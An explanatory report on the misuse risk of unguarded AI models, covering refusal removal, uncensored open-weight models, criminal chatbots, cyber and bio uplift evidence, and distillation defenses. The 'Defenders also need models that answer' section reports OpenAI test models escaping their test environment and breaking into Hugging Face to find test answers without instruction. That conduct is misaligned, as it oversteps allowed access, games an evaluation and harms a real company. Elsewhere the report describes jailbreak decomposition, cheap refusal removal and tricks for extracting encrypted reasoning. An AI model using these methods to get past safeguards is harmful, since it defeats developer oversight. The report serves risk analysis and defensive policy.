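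Moonshot also filtered at a later stage than O'Brien and colleagues did. It describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with more post-training, so any security knowledge K3 got from pretraining would still be in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* therefore gives little reason to expect K3.1 Pro to resist retraining.

Moonshot's two scores compare the models as they came out of training. Because anyone can alter the released version, its score after fine-tuning on security material matters more. If a few days of training brought it back to 90%, removing the data would do little to stop a capable attacker, though it might still affect people who use the model unaltered. Outsiders also can't check which data Moonshot removed or whether the two versions were otherwise the same. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes the unfiltered version only as "similar".

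UK AISI has tested the released model, but its tests don't settle these questions. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests simulated attacks on company networks and didn't cover exploit development. On one network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, did so in two. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so UK AISI didn't need to alter or trick it. The model was clearly still a capable attacker after the data removal, but without a test of the unfiltered version, we can't say how much better that version would have done.

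Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That standard is reasonable if the worry is what AI can do at all, but less reassuring if the worry is who can use it. Developers of closed models can filter requests and ban accounts, so an open model that is a few months behind may still be the best one available to a criminal.

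### What this means for a stolen model

Developers of closed models have had little reason to prepare them for hostile fine-tuning. They also have a commercial reason to leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and rely on filters, since drug companies want a model that understands viruses and security teams want one that can find flaws.

Refusals would be no harder to remove from a stolen model than from an open one. A 2023 experiment removed them from Llama 2 for about $200. Even if it cost a thousand times as much, $200,000 would be a small expense for a government capable of stealing the model.

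A thief would get roughly the hacking ability that the leading American models showed on ExploitBench with their filters off. The thief might get more out of the model by fine-tuning the weights, which the British and American institutes didn't have.

Data filtering is the best of these methods for protecting against theft, because a stolen copy has the same gaps in knowledge as the original. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2025, filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data lowered a model's score on a test of such knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, without noticeably harming its ordinary abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. That reduction is useful, but it leaves most of the knowledge in place. Filtering would be much less attractive for hacking,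 because companies would have to remove a skill they are selling.

Tamper resistance works by making retraining slower and more expensive. This is less of an obstacle to the groups most capable of stealing a frontier model, because they also have the most experts, data and computing power. Tamper resistance would be more useful if the stolen weights later leaked to the public, as LLaMA's did, because it might then stop people with fewer resources.

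Developers can at least find out how dangerous a stolen model would be. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, one of its closed models. The same test would work on a model that a company never intends to publish, and would show what a thief could do with it, which the company can't learn by testing the model with its filters and refusals in place.

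## Are unguarded versions in circulation?

Thousands of unguarded models are in circulation, but nearly all the ones researchers have examined are altered open-weight models. People share these openly, and in tests they answer most harmful requests. Criminals also sell chatbots advertised as special uncensored models, but the ones researchers have traced ran on ordinary open or commercial models. Some people claim that stolen frontier weights are for sale too, but there is no good public evidence for that.

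### How many altered open-weight models are there?

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched a large hosting site for altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It counted 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 repackaged copies (most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers), and 547 models made by blending the weights of several others.

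These figures count pages on the site, so the same model can appear several times in different formats. 10a Labs didn't have people check GPT-5's sorting, so we don't know how many models it misclassified.

About 57% of the altered models and copies were made from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families each account for roughly 30% of the total. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed near half since. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen because it is popular and easy to get, so the rise doesn't show that Chinese models are easier to alter.

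Production sped up in November 2025, after a free tool let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. The number of original altered models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports that the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

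Other counts use broader or narrower definitions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 models by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) inferred which models lacked safeguards from the models and datasets they were built on, and its total includes models that never had safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a more recent figure based on the labels uploaders chose.

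| Source | Date of the count | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | Altered models and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models found through keywords, including repackaged copies |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 11,635 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one method |
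| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels for removed safeguards |

The table can't show whether the total is rising or falling, because each source counted something different. Every count, though, is in the thousands.

Download figures are harder to interpret. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model. The site doesn't publish how many people made them, and someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may download it every time. Lin and colleagues mention a model with over 19 million downloads, but it is an early Mistral model that was released without safeguards, so its popularity is little evidence of demand for altered models.

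### Do the altered models really answer?

A label like "uncensored" is only the uploader's description, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models on 50 unsafe prompts. They complied with an average of 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj also graded 300 by hand and agreed with GPT-5 in all but about one case on whether the model had complied. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

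One of DeepSeek's own students of R1, a model with 14 billion weights, was the least guarded of the five unaltered models. It complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four complied with 18% or less. This fits the earlier finding that R1's students refused far less than ordinary chat models even before anyone tampered with them.

Most of the altered models are much weaker than a frontier model. In 10a Labs' data, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop or gaming computer. A model of that size may answer any question, but it contains limited knowledge.

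Some recent unguarded versions are far more capable. By November 11, 2026, days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, someone was advertising an "unrestricted" version, according to Stokel-Walker. Altered versions of recent models from DeepSeek and Z.AI were also available. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in September, and the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, after Anthropic removed the model's refusals, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request. The uploaders' own versions may work less well, as one uploader claims that its altered GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

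K3.1 Pro is too large for a home computer, but users can run it on rented hardware, where Moonshot can't see what they do with it.

Such software is openly available. WYSU notes that the sites offering it are not black markets, although Representative Andy Ogles used the phrase "kind of the black market" after a demonstration for members of Congress in April 2026. The hosting site's rules prohibit models designed for cyberattacks but don't clearly prohibit removing a model's refusals. In October the site took down a model marketed for offensive hacking but left up others with similar descriptions, and it didn't tell Stokel-Walker why.

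Takedowns also don't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts, which had 936 copies, later disappeared from the site, but anyone who had downloaded its files could keep using them or upload them again.

### What are criminals selling?

The best-known criminal chatbot is WormGPT, which appeared in 2023 and shut down the same year after attracting publicity. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) reports that it ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that had no refusal training to remove.

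Other sellers have since used the WormGPT name. In June 2025 Cato Networks, a security company, reported on two newer versions that customers subscribed to and used through Telegram chatbots. According to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*, the first, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The second, advertised in February 2025, ran on Grok, a commercial model from xAI.

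Hackread's story includes a screenshot of the second chatbot naming Grok as its model. That would be weak evidence by itself, because chatbots sometimes misidentify themselves, but Cato also tested both services and was confident of the result. The Grok version probably wasn't a copy, because its operator seems to have sent customers' messages to xAI's model along with instructions that got around its refusals. If so, xAI could shut the service down by closing the operator's account.

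Both versions had simpler origins than most such services, which CyberScoop says are usually "cobbled together from open-source models" and other tools. 10a Labs later found at least one WormGPT clone among 77 public software projects that used a legally operating company's uncensored AI service or a model the company had commissioned. That company sells access to mainstream models such as Claude and GPT alongside models it openly advertises as uncensored. Different people have thus used the name "WormGPT" for at least four different products, so buyers learn almost nothing from it about the model they are paying for.

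Criminals may not need to buy a special model. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found only 32 listings related to uncensored models. Experienced members were also teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and sharing the scripts. Forums closed to researchers could have more listings, but sellers would struggle to charge much for something people can download for free.

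Erotic role-play has a bigger paying market. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites running on uncensored models, and one reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend an unguarded model. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, including nine malware generators. The rest, such as general chatbots and security tools, were ambiguous because they could serve honest or criminal users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, or an average of seven each, so most probably have few users. The data can't show how many people used the malicious projects to commit a crime.

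### Are stolen frontier weights for sale?

A 2026 research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that underground markets trade in stolen model weights. The group produced the note with AI assistance, which can introduce mistakes, so the claim needs checkable evidence, such as a particular listing or a sample of the file. There seems to be no public report of an investigator authenticating such a sample, so the claim is still only an allegation.

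The note could be right about lesser models, since people have leaked or stolen the weights of several. Stolen weights are also easy to confuse with stolen access. Criminals trade in stolen API keys and fraudulent accounts, so an advertisement for "Claude without limits" could refer to either weights or access.

If someone offered a file and said it was Claude, Anthropic could check the claim most reliably by comparing the file with the original weights. Without Anthropic's help, a buyer could run the file and see whether its answers, mistakes and test scores matched those from the official API. The file's size would rule out some frauds immediately, because a model that fits on a laptop isn't a frontier model.

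A seller who offered only a chatbot would be harder to check, because the chatbot might be passing questions to an ordinary Claude account. One test is to use the chatbot when the real service is down. When Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models worldwide in June 2026, someone reselling an ordinary account would have had to stop or substitute another model. A seller who could still provide Fable's answers would have needed the weights or some other unusual access.

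The lack of authenticated samples is some evidence against a criminal market, but only weak evidence against theft by a state, which would have little reason to sell a stolen model.

### Supposed copies of Claude, GPT and Gemini

Several reports might suggest that an unguarded copy of a particular closed model is in circulation. The table shows what each report most likely described.

| Report | Most likely explanation | Does someone outside the company hold weights? |
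|---|---|---|
| WormGPT running on Grok, 2025 | Access to the real model with instructions to evade its refusals | No |
| "Gemini-2.5" sold by a proxy service | A cheaper model under Gemini's name | Not Gemini's |
| Claude Mythos Preview in a private forum, 2026 | Unauthorized access to the real model, with some filters off | No |
| Small models trained on ChatGPT's answers without the refusals, 2023 | Distilled students | Yes, the students' |
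| Kimi K3 as a copy of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | A separate model, allegedly distilled in part from Fable | Yes, K3's |

The Gemini case comes from tests by CISPA, a German security research center. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that a model sold by a proxy service as "Gemini-2.5" answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. A gap that large is very hard to explain unless the service substituted a worse model. Someone who got a harmful answer from such a service might wrongly conclude that Gemini's safeguards had failed, or that an unguarded Gemini was circulating.

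Unguarded distilled models exist, but the clearest examples are old and small. In 2023 hobbyists took public collections of ChatGPT's answers, deleted the refusals and trained Llama models on the rest. Lin and colleagues describe such filtering as one of the two main ways to train an uncensored model, along with adding harmful examples. The hobbyists did what the White House later accused Chinese labs of doing, though their Llama models picked up little of ChatGPT's ability.

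An "uncensored GPT" can also be an altered version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Making one involves no theft, and the result isn't a copy of the models behind ChatGPT.

The altered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the closest thing to an unguarded copy of Claude that people can download. If K3 learned from Fable's answers, K3.1 Pro, its successor, probably has some of Claude's skills. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro to refuse harmful requests, but someone else altered the published weights to try to remove those refusals.

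## How much does an unguarded copy add to the danger of misuse?

An unguarded copy adds most to the danger when it can do something that no other freely available model can. In hacking, downloadable models can now do roughly what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. For biological weapons, the best open models beat experts on written tests, but trials haven't shown that AI helps beginners succeed in a laboratory. States gain little from a copy that doesn't refuse harmful requests, though a stolen frontier model could still give them a lead.

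### What to compare a copy with

The marginal risk of a copy is the harm people could do with it, less the harm the same people could do without it. Even without the copy, they would still have guarded models that they can trick, older open models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools. As a rough formula:

added harm = H × (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀)

H is the average harm from a successful attack, N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Subscript 1 means with the copy and subscript 0 means without it. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month and 5% succeed. If a copy raises the success rate to 6%, they succeed one more time a month. If it also makes attempts so cheap that criminals make 300 a month, they succeed 13 more times. A copy can therefore add to the danger mainly by making attempts cheaper.

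States, skilled criminals and novices have different alternatives to an unguarded copy. A state with competent AI researchers can train its own model or remove the refusals from an open one, so refusals hardly hinder it. It would care more about how capable a copy is and whether anyone can monitor the state's use of it. Skilled criminals can often jailbreak a guarded model, but an unguarded copy saves them the trouble, and no company can ban their accounts. Refusals are most useful against novices, who may not know how to get around them. But novices can download one of the thousands of models that other people have already removed the refusals from.

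The danger an unguarded copy adds also depends on which guarded models are available. Some leading American models are far easier to jailbreak than others, so someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses may get the same help from a less protected commercial model. In that case, an unguarded copy adds little to the danger.

### How far behind are downloadable models at hacking?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It measured the gap by comparing each open model's release date with those of earlier closed models that performed about as well.

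AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. It also used longer simulated attacks, including "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network. The table also includes the institute's later comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
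| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

The estimate of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested by then. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so those results are limited evidence of how well models do the hardest hacking. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. AISI also didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

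The July comparison matched open models with closed ones released before the big improvements of spring 2026, and UK AISI warned that open models might not repeat those improvements on the same schedule. Kimi K3.1 Pro soon did, and in December AISI called it the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held".

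On the first network, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The second network was harder because the model started outside it with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. Faisal reports that K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts on this network, while Mythos 5 never finished but did about as well on average. These samples are so small that one model could be considerably better than the other. Three successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

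Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the first network and $420 on the second. Real attacks would probably cost more, because these networks, like The Last Ones, had no human defenders. The tests also left out exploit development, a skill in which UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3 was far behind American models.

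Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28 at its developer's prices. A criminal who attacks thousands of small businesses may care more about price than about having the best model.

By the time K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, closed models had moved further ahead. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed in all 12 attempts to break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security than the others and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run. Someone who stole either OpenAI model's weights would not have to wait for an open model to catch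 up, which would be valuable even to a state that already has plenty of models that don't refuse requests.

The time lag also helps separate the danger of copying from the danger of open models in general. Suppose a Chinese lab could have matched Mythos 5 in nine months without distillation, but did it in five with distillation. Copying would then have given attackers the model four months earlier than they would otherwise have had it, and defenders could have used those months to find and fix flaws. We don't know how many months distillation actually saves.

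### Can a model help a novice make a biological weapon?

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but somebody has to do laboratory work to make a biological weapon. A novice therefore needs practical skills, materials and equipment as well as good answers from a model.

OpenAI studied the worst-case misuse of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who was skilled at reinforcement learning and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained it on biology tasks and taught it to use a web browser better.

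SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped test the altered model. The model did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 model and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. On OpenAI's own tests, the altered model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

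OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the altered model to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models. They didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so if anything the comparison overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to them.

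Open models have improved much since then. In November 2026 Reflection AI, an American developer, released an open-weight model called Beam and compared it with 12 others. The table comes from the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The expert scores are only rough comparison points because on some tests the experts answered only questions in their own fields.

| Subject of the test | Expert comparison score | Best open-weight model |
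|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced biology research problems | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61% |

Even unaltered, most of these models also answer sensitive questions. Reflection AI gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. Beam refused 64.6%, and only Muse Glimmer refused more. Gpt-oss refused 61.3%, and the other ten refused 35.9% or fewer. Removing refusals from one of those ten would add less to the danger of misuse than removing them from gpt-oss, because those ten already answer most of the requests. Any substantive response counted as an answer, even a wrong one.

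Written tests don't measure whether a novice could use the answers. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks resembling the steps of making a virus (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other half had only the internet.

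Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, but the AI group got further through the steps on average. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

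This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, even without filters, but it is weaker evidence about today's models. Kimi K3, which is free to download, scores higher on Epoch AI's general index than any model that existed during the trial. People have also had more practice at getting useful help from AI since then.

Studies of computer-based tasks can miss the practical obstacles that Hong and colleagues found. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on such tasks and criticized earlier studies for extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 participants.

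Reflection AI's own trial has the same problem. In it, 20 people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and none did any laboratory work. On a scoring system prepared by experts, the K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

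The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so we can't tell what either model added to an internet search. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually capable, or K3 may greatly help a small share of users. A median score of zero isn't very reassuring if the danger comes from the rare people who succeed.

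For now, the biological evidence points to a smaller added risk than the written tests suggest. But that risk is harder to rule out than the risk from hacking, because researchers can't safely test the whole process and a single success could kill a great many people.

### What misuse has come to light?

The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage involved a guarded model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. The group got around Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details, and the group broke into only a few of its targets.

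Anthropic also reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. In both cases Claude's refusals failed, but Anthropic eventually detected the activity through monitoring and banned the accounts. An attacker who runs a copy on private hardware avoids that monitoring and can't be banned. For skilled attackers, this may help more than the missing refusals.

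The espionage case also suggests that some states care more about capability than about avoiding safeguards. The group could have used a Chinese open-weight model that no American company could monitor. It presumably chose Claude because Claude was better at the work, but that reason becomes weaker as open models improve.

State hackers have also used open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. The malware used a Qwen programming model to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. The requests were ordinary enough that an unaltered model would carry them out, and the model added little because the hackers could have written the commands themselves. They also used it through an online service that could cut them off.

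Some of the clearest harm from open-weight models involves images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available image models to create child sexual abuse images. They could adapt the models on their own computers, where no company could filter their requests. Such models add to the risk of misuse by people with few artistic or technical skills, but this is weak evidence about copies of frontier language models.

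We can't compare the dangers of hosted and open models by counting known cases of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody sees most of what people do with a downloaded model. Investigators may also find the results of an attack without learning which model the attacker used. The known cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open models, but we don't know by how much.

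### Defenders also need models that answer

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). To work out what had happened, the company wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then used Z.AI's GLM-5.2, running on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company's systems.

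The same permissiveness can therefore help an attacker or a defender. Afonin (2026) points out in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* that CAISI criticized GLM-5.2 that same week for helping agents develop exploits. But Hugging Face used the standard version, which refuses most openly malicious requests, so the incident supports publishing models that allow security work more than it supports publishing versions with every refusal removed.

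The attackers were closed models. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking tasks, with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet from their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. This incident is the most direct evidence of what an unguarded frontier model can do to a real company. A thief with the weights could run such a model without OpenAI's monitoring.

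Developers can give defenders more access without publishing an unguarded model. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted security teams greater access to its models' hacking abilities. Such access would help with blocked requests, but a company that can't send confidential records to an outside provider would still need a model on its own machines. A small company might also struggle to get approved during an attack.

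Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further, arguing that restricting access makes everyone less safe because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled teams can already break into almost any organization without AI, so a better model may change little for them. Saxe also notes that AI has been good at deceiving people for several years without transforming cybercrime.

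These are good reasons not to assume that every capable open model is a disaster, but they are less convincing for small organizations that skilled attackers have so far ignored. If an attempt costs $42 and no longer takes weeks of an expert's time, many more targets become worth attacking, and a local clinic or school may not have anyone to run a defensive model. Defenders also have to install fixes without disrupting their systems, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

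Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because the developers monitor them. If so, an open model helps skilled criminals more than comparing its abilities with those of closed models would suggest. Keeping closed models from defenders would also do little to stop those criminals, which supports Saxe's case for wider access to monitored models.

### Why release can't be judged only one model at a time

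A developer can't recall or patch a published model, so it has to judge the danger before release. That includes danger that might emerge later, because a model that seems harmless on its own may become more useful to attackers when someone connects it to new software or trains it further.

The danger a particular hacking model adds usually shrinks with time. Defenders fix the flaws it can find, and newer open models make it obsolete. An old 8-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed adds almost no danger today. Biological knowledge may stay dangerous for much longer, because nobody can patch the human body like software. A model that could reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would remain a threat even after better models appeared.

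Comparing each release only with existing open models can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Reflection AI judged Beam's risk to be limited partly because comparable models were already available. That can be correct for Beam, but the next developer can make the same argument with Beam among the comparable models. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and recommended considering a model's absolute risk (the total harm it makes possible) as well as its marginal risk.

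If the time lag holds, open models will match today's best closed models at hacking during 2027, and Faisal reports that the institute expects this. People could then download a model able to break into a network like Zero Energy, and no developer could withdraw it. The harm would depend partly on whether defenders had found and fixed their own weaknesses by then.

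## What can developers and governments do about copying?

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but every defense also burdens honest customers. A distiller who can afford further training can undo several of these defenses. American law can do little against a company in China that paid for the answers it collected, so Congress is considering sanctions. Nearly all of these measures aim to prevent copying, and few would make a copy safer.

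### Detecting coordinated accounts

A distiller with thousands of accounts can make each one look ordinary. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on July 24 and 25, 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four per user, that fit one pattern for extracting reasoning. The activity had begun at a low level on July 1 and involved 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI says it shut the campaign down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence.

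Developers therefore look for groups of linked accounts, as Anthropic did when tracing the campaigns it disclosed in February, and check whether a group's requests resemble training data. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions that produce far more output than is normal for their price, and single accounts with the traffic of a large company.

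Javaheri and colleagues think this approach is more promising than defenses that treat each answer separately. It could also catch distillers who use a model to grade their student model's answers. But the public reports they reviewed mostly described campaigns that developers had recognized in hindsight. Anthropic seems to have become faster at recognizing them since then. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started extracting reasoning.

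Honest customers can look suspicious too. A law firm might run the same prompt on 50,000 contracts, and a safety researcher might send thousands of nearly identical questions from a new account. A developer that automatically bans accounts for such patterns will lose some of these customers or have to pay people to review their appeals.

### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make each fraudulent account more expensive to open, but they only establish who opened an account, not who is using it. Distillers can still buy accounts that real people opened or go through transfer stations.

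Developers are far from knowing who their users are. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026).

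Strict identity checks make more sense for customers who want unusually high usage limits or access to the most capable models than for every user. Asking everyone for a passport would burden millions of people in order to stop a few companies, and it would do little to stop an American citizen from reselling access.

### Protecting the reasoning

Developers hide or summarize reasoning traces because student models learn so much from them. In Anthropic's test with students of Claude Opus 4.8, one trained on full traces scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to Xu Chao's article, which also reported the account bans.

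A distiller may be able to recover most of that difference. Javaheri and colleagues asked a weak open model to write out full reasoning from the summaries and final answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They trained a Llama student on the result, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For Claude and GPT, they also trained students on the real hidden traces, which they had extracted through a security flaw. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on reconstructed reasoning did about as well as those trained on the real traces.

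The reconstructed traces could differ from the originals and still work, because they only had to help the student solve a hard problem occasionally. Reinforcement learning could then make it solve such problems reliably. Javaheri and colleagues used students with at most 3 billion weights and tested them only on math, so summaries may still protect more difficult skills in larger models. They point out that earlier tests of distillation defenses, including one by Anthropic, stopped before reinforcement learning.

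Summaries also make a model less useful, because a customer who can't see the full reasoning has more trouble finding out where an answer went wrong. But summaries can keep the model from revealing passwords or other private information that appears in its reasoning.

Distillers have also tried to get the hidden traces themselves. Claude's API returns its reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's program sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the conversation before the block to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The operators in OpenAI's case similarly copied encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and asked the model to transcribe it. Attackers can also pass the block to a weaker model from the same family, which is easier to trick.

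Anthropic's API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages as before, and returns an error if it doesn't. This check for edited conversations applies to every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. Several recent models also accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller can't move saved conversations to a new account after a ban.

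Many honest developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or give an agent a new tool. They now have to change their software or let the API discard the old reasoning, which can raise their costs by making Claude write many more tokens.

### How much have these defenses achieved?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures reasoning tokens extracted. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary answers, finished code or records of agents at work, all of which can train a student model.

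Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so some of the decline could come from distillers switching to a method it doesn't recognize or to a rival's model. Even a 99% cut might leave a useful amount. Cutting the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba by 90% to 99% would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million, and DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 800,000 examples.

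Anthropic gave up substantial revenue to get this result by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of requests from distillers, who are paying customers. A developer that doesn't block distillers keeps that revenue. Anthropic wants other companies to add defenses too, because distillers will otherwise switch to whichever good model is easiest to copy.

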